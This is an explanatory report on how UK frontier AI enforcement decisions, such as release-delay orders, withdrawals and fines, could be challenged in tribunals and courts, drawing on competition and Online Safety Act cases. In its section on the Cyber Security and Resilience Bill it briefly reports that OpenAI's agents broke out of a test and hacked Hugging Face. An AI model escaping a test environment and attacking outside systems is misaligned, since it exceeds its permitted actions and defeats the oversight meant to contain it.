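# Appeals and judicial review of UK frontier AI enforcement decisions

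## The decisions at issue and the courts that could review them

In the United Kingdom, a company that objects to a regulator's decision can usually challenge it in a court or specialist tribunal. Some tribunals can weigh the evidence themselves and replace the regulator's decision with their own. In other cases, the court only checks that the regulator kept within its legal powers, acted fairly and reasoned rationally. Parliament normally specifies the form of challenge when it creates the regulator's powers. If it specifies none, the company can still ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful.

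The UK has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable current general-purpose models. In November 2026 a committee of MPs proposed a regulator that could delay or forbid a model's release. A developer facing such an order, or a fine, would want to know who could overturn it, on what grounds, and whether the model would have to stay off the market while the challenge was decided.

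### Voluntary testing and a proposed regulator

As of December 2026, the UK has no statute on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests the leading models but has no statutory power to demand access to them. It depends on voluntary cooperation, as SCL, the UK's society for technology lawyers, notes in its summary of the committee's report.

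The government therefore has to negotiate AISI's access to models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to retain AISI's access to models before release. By then AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At the start of December, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking AI companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A developer that declined the offer would have no order to challenge, because it would only be refusing a request.

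The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants enforceable powers instead. Its report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689), calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator would be able to require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Developers had told the MPs they would not release unsafe models. The committee replied that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

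The committee would also have ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the resulting requirements. If ministers had already set a risk threshold in law, a developer contesting a delay in court would mostly argue that its model was within it. If they had not, the regulator would in practice be choosing the threshold and applying it in the same decision, and the developer could challenge both. The committee found ten weaknesses in the present arrangements, including the lack of risk thresholds and of definitions of unacceptable harm.

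There is no statutory appeal route for frontier AI decisions, because Parliament has not yet legislated for them. The committee thinks Parliament, the public and companies should be told who decides on the limits, on what evidence, and "with what right of challenge". SCL's summary of the recommendations gives no further detail on this right, and names no court, tribunal or standard of review. The government is also free to reject a select committee's recommendations.

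### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The closest thing the UK has to frontier AI legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with cyber security. It would update rules that have applied to essential services such as health, energy and water since 2018. It would also bring data centres and managed IT providers under those rules, require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raise the fines for breaches.

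Pressure to add AI to the cyber bill grew over the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI, and another from Lord Birt for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government was rejecting. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Narayan's package of 12 October was milder. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

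A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government establish how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the firm HelmGuard, wants a tougher law and reads the clause narrowly. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, he says it would let the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but would not make reporting near misses compulsory. He adds that when the MP Chi Onwurah pressed the minister in the Commons for a case that the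 clause would cover, the minister had no example ready and said he might have to write to her. Elle Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it far more widely in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those who refuse. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, she says, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

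The government's stated purpose fits Miller's reading better, but it does not answer Smith's point, which is about what the wording would permit. The regulations will probably settle much of this. Either way, the powers these writers describe concern information, inspection and testing, and fall short of a power to order that a model stay off the market.

The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records its introduction in November 2025, its third reading in the Commons on 16 June 2026 and its committee stage in the Lords in September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. About a week later, 10 Downing Street still said the government "will pass" the Bill, and promised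 a further amendment on a review of whether the rules should cover government services. The Bill does have a schedule on enforcement and appeals for its own cyber regime. TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2026) records that MPs agreed this schedule in committee in February, which was eight months before the AI clause appeared.

### The "last-resort" shutdown amendment

One proposal for the same Bill went much further than the AI clause, and its drafters did consider the courts. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a new clause, NC12, for the Commons report stage, with eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independent benches. The clause would have allowed regulations empowering the Secretary of State, in an emergency, to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data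 centre uses or deploys.

The threshold was high. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network had suffered a security or operational compromise, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI system also had to be already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The Secretary of State could therefore have used the power to take a model out of use, but not to hold back an unreleased one.

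Sobel's clause provided for review unevenly. It would have made it an offence for data centre operators to ignore certain preparatory duties, such as installing the equipment needed for a shutdown. If the Secretary of State suspected such an offence and closed premises or turned off systems, the operator or provider was to receive written reasons and notice of a right to apply to the High Court. The court could then make any order it thought fit, including confirming, varying or cancelling the requirements, adding new ones, or ordering compensation. These remedies are closer to those of a full appeal than to those normally available when a court reviews a decision for lawfulness.

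The shutdown direction itself had no express route of this kind. It was instead subject to a political check, which required the Secretary of State to lay a report with reasons before Parliament within seven days and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. An operator that wanted to challenge the direction in court would have had to seek ordinary judicial review. Even to use the express right where it did apply, a developer that rented its computing would have had to show that it counted as the "provider".

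On 3 June, thirteen days before the report-stage debate, Parliament's record showed no decision on the clause, and 10 Downing Street's description of the Bill in December includes no shutdown power. The clause is not law and is useful mainly as an example of how drafters might handle review in this field.

### Four kinds of decision

The powers in these proposals would produce different sorts of decision, and a developer would have different reasons for fighting each.

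A *demand for access or information* requires the developer to hand over documents, answer questions or let testers use the model. The AI clause in the Cyber Bill comes closest to this. The developer would probably object that the demand exceeds the regulator's powers or would expose valuable secrets. A court cannot undo the disclosure once testers have seen the material, so a developer with a serious objection has to bring its challenge before it complies.

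A *release-delay order* forbids the developer to release a model in the UK for a stated time or until it meets a condition. It corresponds to the committee's power to delay deployment, and a prohibition amounts to the same order without an end date. The committee's power to pause training would raise similar issues earlier in a model's development. A release-delay order rests on a forecast, because nobody has yet suffered harm from the model in general use and the regulator has to infer from tests what people might do with it. The order may also expire before any court has ruled on it.

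A *withdrawal order* takes a model off the market after release, as the committee's power to suspend services would allow. By then the regulator may have evidence from real use, but customers may have built the model into their own products and would suffer from a sudden stop. The committee also heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have widely copied and distributed them. For the same reason, if a court let a developer publish a downloadable model while a challenge to a delay order was pending, the regulator might be unable to enforce the order even if it won.

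A *fine* punishes a breach that has already happened, so the facts are mostly historical. Correspondence often shows what the regulator asked for, when, and what the developer sent back. SCL's list of the powers the committee wants does not include fines, though they are a standard tool of UK regulators and the Cyber Bill relies on them. A developer that successfully challenges a fine can recover the money, but not any weeks it lost on the market.

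### An invented example

An invented example makes the differences between the forms of challenge easier to see. Suppose that Parliament has created the new regulator and that a developer is about to release a frontier model in the UK. The regulator runs cyber tests and, because of the results, orders a 12-week delay, which costs the developer £4 million a week in UK revenue. The regulator also fines the developer £20 million for withholding access that the testers had asked for.

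Over its full term, the delay order costs the developer £48 million, well over twice the fine, and its cost overtakes the fine after five weeks. Each week that passes reduces the value of a successful challenge to the order by £4 million. The two decisions are also linked. If the developer kept the testers away from part of the model, the evidence for the delay may be thin for that reason, and a developer that complained of thin evidence would have to explain its own part in it.

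### Forms of challenge

In a *merits appeal*, the tribunal decides whether the decision was right on the facts and the law, and can usually replace it. The best-known UK venue for such regulatory cases is the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), where judges, economists and other experts hear challenges to competition decisions and some other regulatory decisions. In the example, the tribunal could hear cyber specialists from both sides, conclude that the test results justified only six weeks, and substitute a six-week delay. It could also find that the developer did withhold access but that £20 million was too much, and set a lower figure.

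*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it made the best decision. In England and Wales, the Administrative Court, part of the High Court, hears these cases, and the claimant first needs its permission to proceed. The equivalent courts are Scotland's Court of Session and Northern Ireland's High Court in Belfast. The developer in the example might argue that the statute gave the regulator no power to order a delay on these grounds, or that the regulator never let it respond to the test results. If the developer won, the court would normally quash the decision (cancel it) and remit it (send it back to the regulator to decide again). The regulator could then correct its procedure and impose the same 12-week delay. A developer would have this route if Parliament created the order without providing for appeals.

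An *appeal on judicial review principles* falls between the two. Parliament gives the company a statutory right of appeal to a tribunal, but requires the tribunal to apply the tests of judicial review. The main example in technology regulation is the Online Safety Act, under which companies can appeal certain decisions of the communications regulator, Ofcom, to the Upper Tribunal, the senior UK tribunal for statutory appeals. Under such a scheme, if the regulator had acted lawfully and rationally, the tribunal could not shorten the delay merely because it would have chosen six weeks itself. The choice of tribunal does not settle the standard, because the CAT decides some cases on the merits and others on judicial review principles. A developer promised "an appeal to the CAT" would have to read the statute to find out which standard applied.

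*Interim relief*, which can accompany any of these forms, is a temporary order that applies until the court or tribunal decides the challenge. The developer in the example might ask for permission to release the model, perhaps to a limited group of customers, while the case continued. It would not need to ask if the statute gave challenges suspensive effect, meaning that bringing a case automatically stops the decision from applying. Without interim relief or suspensive effect, the 12-week order stays in force during the case and may expire before the developer wins a ruling.

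## What judicial review examines

A developer that asks a court to review a release-delay order must identify a legal fault in it. Courts apply the same list of faults, known as grounds of review, to all public bodies, so cases about other regulators are a fair guide to how a challenge to a frontier AI regulator would go.

Competition law has the closest parallels, because its regulators also make forecasts from technical evidence and then order companies to take expensive steps. Under section 120 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a company can challenge a merger decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), which must apply the same principles as a court hearing a judicial review. The same standard governs challenges to market investigations, in which the CMA examines a whole market.

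Two rulings are especially useful. In both, a company contested an order to sell part of its business and lost. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *BAA Limited v Competition Commission* (2012) concerned an order by the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, for an airport owner to sell Stansted. The Court of Appeal's *Cérélia Group Holdings SAS & Anr v CMA* (2024) concerned an order for a French dough manufacturer to sell Jus-Rol, a pastry brand it had just bought.

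Suppose the statute in the invented example allows the regulator, after consulting the developer, to delay a model that is likely to cause serious harm. The 12-week order relies on the regulator's cyber tests and on a forecast that criminals would misuse the model.

### The ordinary grounds

If the regulator has *misread the statute*, the court can correct it without much deference, because judges decide for themselves what an Act means. The developer might argue that the regulator had read "likely" as meaning "possible". If the court agreed, it would normally quash the order, however good the tests were.

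How closely a court examines a decision depends heavily on the wording of the statute. Cérélia argued that the CMA had no power to extend its 24-week inquiry by eight weeks. The Act allows an extension only if the CMA "considers that there are special reasons", and Cérélia said that a large volume of submissions from the companies was not a special reason. The Court of Appeal held that the meaning of "special" was a legal question for the tribunal, but that the word "considers" gave the CMA fairly broad discretion. If a statute let a regulator delay a model that it "considers" likely to cause serious harm, the developer would therefore have much less to argue about than if the statute required that the model "is" likely to cause it.

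*Unfair procedure* usually means that the regulator did not tell the company enough about the case against it or did not let it reply. In Cérélia the court said that a regulator holding confidential evidence must still convey the gist of it. Confidentiality would matter in AI testing because a developer that had seen the test questions could train its model on them. The regulator could probably keep the questions secret, but it would have to explain what the tests measured and why the results worried it.

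Companies sometimes win on this ground. *UK Court of Appeal Signals Greater Scrutiny of CMA Merger Decisions* (Batchelor, Luoma and Wolfe) describes Meta's challenge to the CMA's decision on its purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. Meta lost on the evidence but showed that the CMA should not have redacted third-party information that formed part of the CMA's reasoning. The CMA had to take the decision again.

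Cérélia's own fairness argument failed. The company complained that the CMA had called competition from Henglein, a German dough supplier, "material" in its first report and then, without warning, "limited" in its second. The court found no real change between the reports, because the first had already described Henglein as a weaker competitor for large retailers' contracts. A developer making this complaint would need to identify something in the final order that it never had a chance to answer.

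The appearance of bias is another form of unfairness. BAA brought an earlier case over a Commission member's connection with an interested party, winning in the CAT in 2009 but losing in the Court of Appeal in 2010. A frontier AI regulator would probably recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for the laboratories, so it would have to watch for staff who own shares in a former employer or remain loyal to it.

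Complaints about poor reasons tend to succeed less often. In BAA, the Competition Appeal Tribunal said it would not go through long reports "with a fine-tooth comb", and that a company must show that the inadequate reasons had genuinely prejudiced it. The judges in Cérélia thought the CMA's notice extending its inquiry looked like an "identikit document", but they upheld the extension because a later witness statement expanded on the notice's reasons without adding new ones.

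*Inadequate enquiry* looks like the most promising ground for an argument about testing. A decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to answer the question it has to decide under the statute. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a House of Lords case between the education secretary and Tameside council. The academic article *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* describes inadequate enquiry as a routine ground of challenge that has succeeded in planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax cases.

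The regulator has considerable freedom to decide how much enquiry is enough. Under the BAA ruling, a court should step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the enquiries made, not merely because further enquiries would have been sensible. The New Law Journal's *Akzo Nobel NV V Competition Commission* (2013) records a case in which the CAT used the same approach a year later.

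Suppose that, in the invented case, the regulator tested the model only with its safeguards switched off and never checked whether the version on sale would block the same attacks. It is hard to see how the regulator could then decide whether releasing that version was likely to cause serious harm, and the developer would have a respectable argument against the decision. A complaint that the regulator ran 40 tests when it could have run 400 would be much weaker.

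The ground of *irrelevant considerations* is closely related to the Tameside duty, which legal guidance from Lexis+ treats as a development of the older rule that a decision-maker must weigh everything relevant and disregard everything irrelevant. The purpose of the statute largely determines which considerations are relevant. A regulator that delayed the model to give a British competitor time to catch up would break the rule, because Parliament granted the power in order to prevent harm. Officials would rarely record such a motive, so the developer might struggle to prove it.

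Developers would more often complain that the regulator had left something out. BAA argued that the Commission had counted the transaction costs of selling Stansted but ignored what shareholders would lose from a quick sale in a depressed market. The developer's £48 million in lost revenue is a similar loss. The developer would have a case if the statute made that loss relevant and the regulator never considered it. If the regulator considered it but gave it little weight, the developer would normally have no case, because the regulator decides how much weight to give it.

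The traditional test for *irrationality* is whether the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. In regulatory cases, the parties mostly argue about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Under *BAA*, the Commission needed evidence "of some probative value" from which it could rationally reach its view.

The Tobii/Smartbox merger case shows how a regulator can fail that test. As Batchelor and colleagues explain, the CMA had evidence about a merged company refusing to supply its rivals altogether, but the harm it found was that the company would supply them on worse terms. It had gathered no evidence on whether that strategy would be profitable, and the CAT held that the finding was irrational. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by testing whether a model helps expert hackers and then concluding that the model would let novices carry out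 attacks.

A court may leave an order in place even if the developer proves a fault. The Court of Appeal said it would have left the Cérélia decision in place even if the extension had been unlawful, because the CMA would inevitably have reached the same result on time and the companies had lost only two months. By statute, the High Court must also generally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The developer in the example could reply that delay would cost it more than it cost Cérélia, since eight extra weeks would mean another £32 million.

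### How closely courts examine the evidence

BAA is a good guide to how courts review forecasts because the Commission had little direct evidence for its own. In 2009 it found that common ownership of Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted prevented competition, and it required BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted. It expected much of the benefit to come from rivalry over new runways. In 2010, after BAA had sold Gatwick, a new government ruled out new runways in the south-east. The Commission reconsidered and decided in 2011 that BAA must still sell Stansted, because competition would help airlines and passengers even within existing capacity.

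BAA argued that the Commission had not gathered the information it needed to judge whether these smaller, unquantified benefits outweighed the costs. It also said the Commission had used mismatched figures to compare Stansted's profits with those of other European airports. The Commission replied that a year of competition from an independent Gatwick had given it a natural experiment. It asked the tribunal to judge the adequacy of its enquiries by rationality alone.

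The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that standard. It said that, like any court carrying out judicial review, it should show particular restraint in "second guessing" the predictions of an expert and experienced body. The Commission could not measure a competitive market for London airports because none existed, so it had to rely on economic theory and its experience of other markets. The tribunal expected a regulator to take particular care before forcing the sale of a major asset, but this narrowed the Commission's freedom only to a limited extent. The tribunal dismissed BAA's application, according to its official summary.

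In BAA, the lack of a working market gave the tribunal a reason to allow the Commission more discretion. A regulator that delays an unreleased model would be in much the same position, so the lack of real-world evidence might not help a developer challenge the order.

Twelve years later, the Cérélia case clarified how closely a tribunal should examine a regulator's decision. Cérélia and Jus-Rol were the two largest suppliers of ready-to-bake dough to UK grocers, with a combined share of between 60% and 80%. The companies and the CMA disagreed about whether smaller suppliers could stop the merged business from raising prices. Cérélia pointed to Bells, a Scottish manufacturer that had recently won a supermarket contract and had the capacity to take on another. In its own documents, Cérélia had treated Bells as a competitor. Cérélia said this evidence contradicted the CMA's finding that Bells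 was only a "limited" constraint.

The CMA answered that Bells would remain less than a quarter the size of the merged business even if it won another large contract, and that most retailers did not regard it as a credible alternative. The CAT had upheld the finding, while accepting that the CMA might reasonably have reached a different one.

The Court of Appeal was uneasy about how the CAT had described its own job, because parts of the CAT's judgment suggested that the facts were hardly its concern. The appeal judges said that a specialist tribunal may need to make a "deep dive" into the evidence, and that how closely it examines the evidence is separate from how much freedom the regulator then has. Judges give regulators little freedom when the dispute is about what a document means, and more when the regulator has had to weigh a mass of conflicting evidence. The court drew this approach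 from *IBA Healthcare*, a 2004 case in which the CAT had studied the evidence on a health software merger more closely than the regulator had, and quashed the clearance.

The appeal judges then read all the evidence on Bells and Henglein for themselves. They found that it was mixed and that the CMA had not misunderstood any document. The CMA had to predict how far small rivals would hold back a much larger business, and it had enough evidence for the conclusion it reached, so its decision stood.

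Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Batchelor and colleagues think scrutiny will probably increase, and wonder whether the CMA will become more cautious about theories of harm that depend on the future and have limited evidence. The law firm Travers Smith puts more weight on continuity, pointing out that courts refuse to hear a full merits appeal under the name of judicial review and that the CAT applies no stricter principles than an ordinary court. The Court of Appeal had said much the same about the CAT in *British Sky Broadcasting Group plc and another v Competition Commission and another* (2010).

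Travers Smith seems right about the principles and Batchelor and colleagues about the practice. The Cérélia judges said that the CAT's expertise might lead it to criticise a complex evaluation that a non-specialist court would accept. A specialist tribunal might therefore examine a developer's evidence more closely than the Administrative Court would, even under the same legal test. But the CAT's expertise is in economics and competition, so it would need members who understand AI testing to have the same advantage in a frontier AI case.

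### Proportionality and Convention rights

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to act compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights. If a release-delay order limits one of the developer's Convention rights, the court must ask whether the limit is proportionate. The parties in BAA agreed that a proportionate measure must be effective in achieving a legitimate aim, be no more onerous than the aim requires, be the least onerous of any equally effective options, and not cause harm out of proportion to the aim.

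Suppose the developer had offered to release the model only to vetted customers, with its cyber functions disabled. A court applying this test would have to ask whether the offer would have protected the public as well as a full delay would have. Under ordinary rationality review, the court might address that question only indirectly, by asking whether the regulator had good enough reasons for rejecting the offer.

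BAA relied on the right to property, which protects companies as well as individuals. A developer's model and the intellectual property in it would very probably count as possessions. A 12-week delay would restrict how the developer used them without taking them away. Lost revenue is harder to claim for, because the European Court of Human Rights does not generally treat income that a business only hopes to earn as a possession. The developer would do better to base its claim on the model itself and any contracts it had already signed.

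Winning that point might help the developer very little. The Competition Appeal Tribunal held in BAA that when an expert body makes a social or economic judgement of this kind, the court asks only whether it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The Tribunal considered this essentially the same as the ordinary rationality test. If the forced sale of an airport attracted no stricter review, a temporary delay to a product probably would not either. An outright ban with no end date would give the developer a better argument.

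A court might examine an enforcement decision more closely if it interfered with freedom of expression. The BAA ruling recognised that in some Convention cases a court must examine whether the reasons for an interference were "relevant and sufficient", which can require better evidence. It cited cases including *Vogt v Germany*, which concerned a teacher dismissed for her activities in the Communist Party.

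UK courts do not appear to have decided whether releasing a model counts as expression. The Convention protects the freedom to impart and receive information and ideas. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) alongside a research paper looks much like a publisher, and people who use a chatbot receive information from it. But an order based on cyber tests responds to what the model can do to computer systems, and the developer could still publish its research and criticise the order in public. The argument that release is expression would be weakest for a paid service that carried out computing tasks for customers, since little of that resembles publishing.

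Even if the court accepted that the order limited expression, the Convention allows restrictions that are necessary for public safety or the prevention of crime. The regulator could also point to the rights of people whom the model might harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* lists the lack of any power to prevent a dangerous release as a gap in current protection. The developer would have its best chance if the regulator had ignored a narrower measure that would have worked just as well.

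### A misread benchmark and a disputed forecast

Judges can examine the facts in a judicial review, although companies that want merits appeals sometimes complain that they don't. In Cérélia, the judges read the whole evidence file on the disputed competitors. Two versions of the invented case show which factual arguments can succeed.

In the first version, the testers gave the model 30 simulated attacks. They reported that it completed nine by itself and another 12 with hints from a human specialist. In its decision, the regulator stated that the model completed all 21 by itself. Its published policy is to delay any model that completes more than half by itself.

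The developer can put the two documents side by side, and the judge can see that the regulator has misread one of them without taking a view on cyber security. The Court of Appeal has said that a tribunal can correct a regulator's misreading of its evidence, whether the tribunal calls the decision irrational or unsupported by the evidence. Ordinary judicial review also has a ground for plain mistakes of fact. In *E v Home Secretary*, an asylum case from 2004, the Court of Appeal required that the true fact be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, that the mistake have played a material part in the decision, and that the challenger not have caused it.

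The developer would have a good chance of meeting these conditions, because the correct figure is 30% and the policy requires more than 50%. Its chance would be much lower if the regulator had a second, independent reason for the delay. Even if the developer won, the regulator might still justify a new order by explaining why nine unaided attacks were reason enough to depart from its policy.

In the second version, the regulator reads the tests correctly and asks five security specialists what would happen if the developer released the model. Three expect more successful attacks on British companies, because criminals would adopt the model faster than IT departments could. The other two expect no increase, because defenders would use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. The regulator explains why it prefers the majority's view and orders the delay. The developer then produces a sixth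 specialist, more eminent than the other five, who agrees with the minority.

This challenge would probably fail. The court could read every report and question whether the regulator had understood them, but it would find some evidence for the forecast and a reasoned choice between competing views. The sixth specialist would show that a different forecast was also reasonable. The CAT accepted the same about Bells, and the CMA still won that case. Under BAA, the court must also show restraint towards an expert regulator's predictions, and it would be more cautious still if the forecast involved national security.

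A new AI regulator might receive slightly less deference than the Competition Commission did. The BAA ruling refers to a body that is experienced as well as expert, and a regulator in its first year would have little track record. Under the select committee's plan, AISI would supply the technical evidence, so the regulator could rely on its expertise. If the regulator departed from AISI's advice, it would need to explain why.

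The developer would also have a better case if it found a fault in how the regulator made the forecast. The three specialists might have assumed that anyone could download the model, when the developer planned to offer it only through a monitored online service. Their evidence would then concern a different release from the one before the regulator, much as the CMA's evidence in Tobii concerned a different business strategy. Or the regulator might never have asked how defenders would use the model, which would raise the Tameside duty. In either case the developer could win without the judge having to decide which specialists were right.

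## How challenges to Ofcom work under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023* against social media platforms, search engines and other online services with users in the UK. A government that wanted to set up a frontier AI regulator quickly could copy the Act's appeal provisions almost word for word.

Companies can appeal to the Upper Tribunal under two sections of the Act. Section 167 covers the register of services that owe extra duties, and section 168 covers enforcement. Companies have to challenge most of Ofcom's other decisions in the High Court.

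### Appeals about the register

Category 1 of the register covers services on which users see what other users post, and it carries the heaviest duties. For example, companies in it must let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity. Category 2A covers search engines, and Category 2B covers other services with users' posts.

Under section 167, only a provider can appeal, and only against Ofcom's decision to add its service to the register or its refusal to remove it. A children's charity that thought Ofcom had wrongly left a platform off the register would have to go to the High Court.

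A provider that appeals against its listing need not comply with the extra duties until the appeal ends. It gets no such pause if it appeals against a refusal to remove it from the list, and section 168 provides no equivalent pause for appeals against enforcement decisions.

### Appeals against enforcement decisions and fines

The Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal) Rules 2008* (2026) describes the three kinds of decision covered by section 168. A *technology notice* orders a service to use or develop technology to deal with terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. A *confirmation decision* is a finding that a company has broken its duties, and can require the company to put things right, pay a fine, or both. A *penalty notice* fines a company for ignoring a technology notice or the steps in a confirmation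 decision, or for not paying Ofcom's fees.

Anyone with a "sufficient interest" in one of these decisions may appeal. The company that received the decision can appeal without permission, but anyone else needs permission from the Upper Tribunal. For instance, a privacy group might seek permission to appeal a technology notice that required a service to scan its users' files.

The company itself does not need permission to appeal, which is an advantage over ordinary judicial review, where a judge can throw out weak arguments before a full hearing. But the company has less time to start its case, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. The law firm adds that it is still unclear how the Upper Tribunal will manage these appeals, including how the two sides will exchange evidence.

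Both sections use the judicial review standard, so companies will not get a full merits review, as Linklaters (2026) points out.

The Upper Tribunal's powers are just as narrow. It can only either dismiss the appeal or quash the decision and remit it to Ofcom, with or without directions on how to reconsider it.

The same rules apply to fines. If Parliament had copied section 168 for the invented developer's £20 million fine, a tribunal that thought £12 million about right could not set that figure, or quash the fine just because £20 million seemed rather high. It could quash the fine if the regulator had made a legal error, such as using worldwide revenue in the calculation when the statute referred to UK revenue. The regulator would then recalculate the fine, and might lawfully reach a similar sum.

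### Decisions that go to the High Court

Pinsent Masons' *Costs rules stand for Online Safety Act appeals* explains that Ofcom's other decisions may be open to challenge only by judicial review in the Administrative Court. The same applies to regulations that ministers make under the Act. The claimant must act promptly, and in any event within three months of the decision, according to Mondaq's *How Can A Regulated Provider Challenge A Decision Taken By Ofcom* (2025).

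Meta used this route in May 2026 to challenge how Ofcom calculates its fees and maximum fines. Ofcom bases both on a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. For certain breaches, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of that revenue, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* puts Meta's likely fee at a few tens of millions of pounds a year, so the possible fines matter far more to the company. An appeal against a fine would go to the Upper Tribunal, but Meta is contesting the formula in the High Court before Ofcom has fined it. At the end of October, Meta was still waiting for judgment.

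Challenges to information notices, which are Ofcom's demands for data, also go to the High Court. These notices closely resemble the access demands a frontier AI regulator might make. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful material. The companies said the notices were too broad, and X said compliance would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. Lord Justice Singh and Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled against the companies on 30 October.

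According to The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the judges used two standards in the same case. They held that Ofcom decides what information it "requires", and that a court asks only whether its view was rational. But a notice must also be proportionate under the Act, and the judges decided that question for themselves.

The companies lost on proportionality because their evidence of heavy compliance costs did not separate the cost of the notices from the cost of duties they already had under the Act. The judges wanted a baseline and proof of the additional burden. They left open how far repeated requests might together become disproportionate.

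The case also shows that the permission stage can remove most of a challenge. The judges refused permission on most of the companies' grounds, including complaints that Ofcom had ignored its own guidance and made up its mind in advance. Only proportionality and the related human rights argument received a full ruling.

### Time limits and costs

Most cases in the Upper Tribunal are appeals from other tribunals, and its rules were not well suited to the new appeals against Ofcom. In February 2026 the Tribunal Procedure Committee, an independent body that writes those rules, consulted on two changes proposed by Ofcom and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

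Ofcom proposed that people other than the company that received the decision should apply for permission to appeal within one month of Ofcom publishing details of the decision. The committee preferred three months, the limit for similar applications about decisions on who may work with vulnerable people.

Ofcom also wanted the loser to pay the winner's costs. Under the usual rule for cases of this kind, the Upper Tribunal can order a party to pay only if that party, or its lawyers, behaved unreasonably. Ofcom said that appellants under the Act would typically be businesses, some very large, and that their cases would be complex and involve a lot of evidence. It argued that if it could not recover its costs even after winning, it might be put off taking decisions in the public interest. The committee provisionally agreed to drop the usual rule and let the Upper Tribunal develop its own practice.

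Only five responses arrived. Two came from trade bodies, techUK and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, one from the Wikimedia Foundation and two from individuals. All three organisations opposed the change on costs. One said that small businesses and charities run most of the services the Act covers, and that fear of paying for Ofcom's lawyers would deter them from bringing good cases.

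In August the committee published its *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal)* (2026). It kept the three-month limit, noting that the Upper Tribunal can already extend time in complex cases. It dropped the proposed change on costs because Ofcom can recover its litigation costs through the fees it charges regulated companies.

Each side normally pays its own legal costs. A company that loses therefore doesn't usually have to pay Ofcom's costs, but a company that wins usually can't recover its own, whereas in the High Court it could often recover much of them. For a large platform, these costs are trivial compared with a fine of 10% of revenue. They matter much more to a charity or a small AI developer with one product.

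### Orders that need a court's approval first

Ofcom cannot block a website by itself. It has to ask a court for an order, usually directed at other companies that the website relies on.

A *service restriction order* imposes requirements on businesses that provide supporting services, such as taking payments or supplying advertising. Section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows an interim version, which can bind these businesses whether they operate from inside or outside the UK. An *access restriction order* can require internet providers to block the service. Ofcom can apply for one under section 146 only if it considers that a service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Section 147 allows an interim access restriction order where a breach is likely but Ofcom has not yet established it.

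These orders are for continuing breaches of the Act's duties. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* explains that an unpaid fine alone does not justify blocking a site, and that neither Ofcom nor the UK courts can use these powers to shut a site down worldwide.

When a court has to approve an order in advance, the regulator must bring the case and persuade the judge, and the service stays available until it succeeds. When a court reviews an order afterwards, the company must bring the case and prove a legal fault, and the order normally stays in force during the case.

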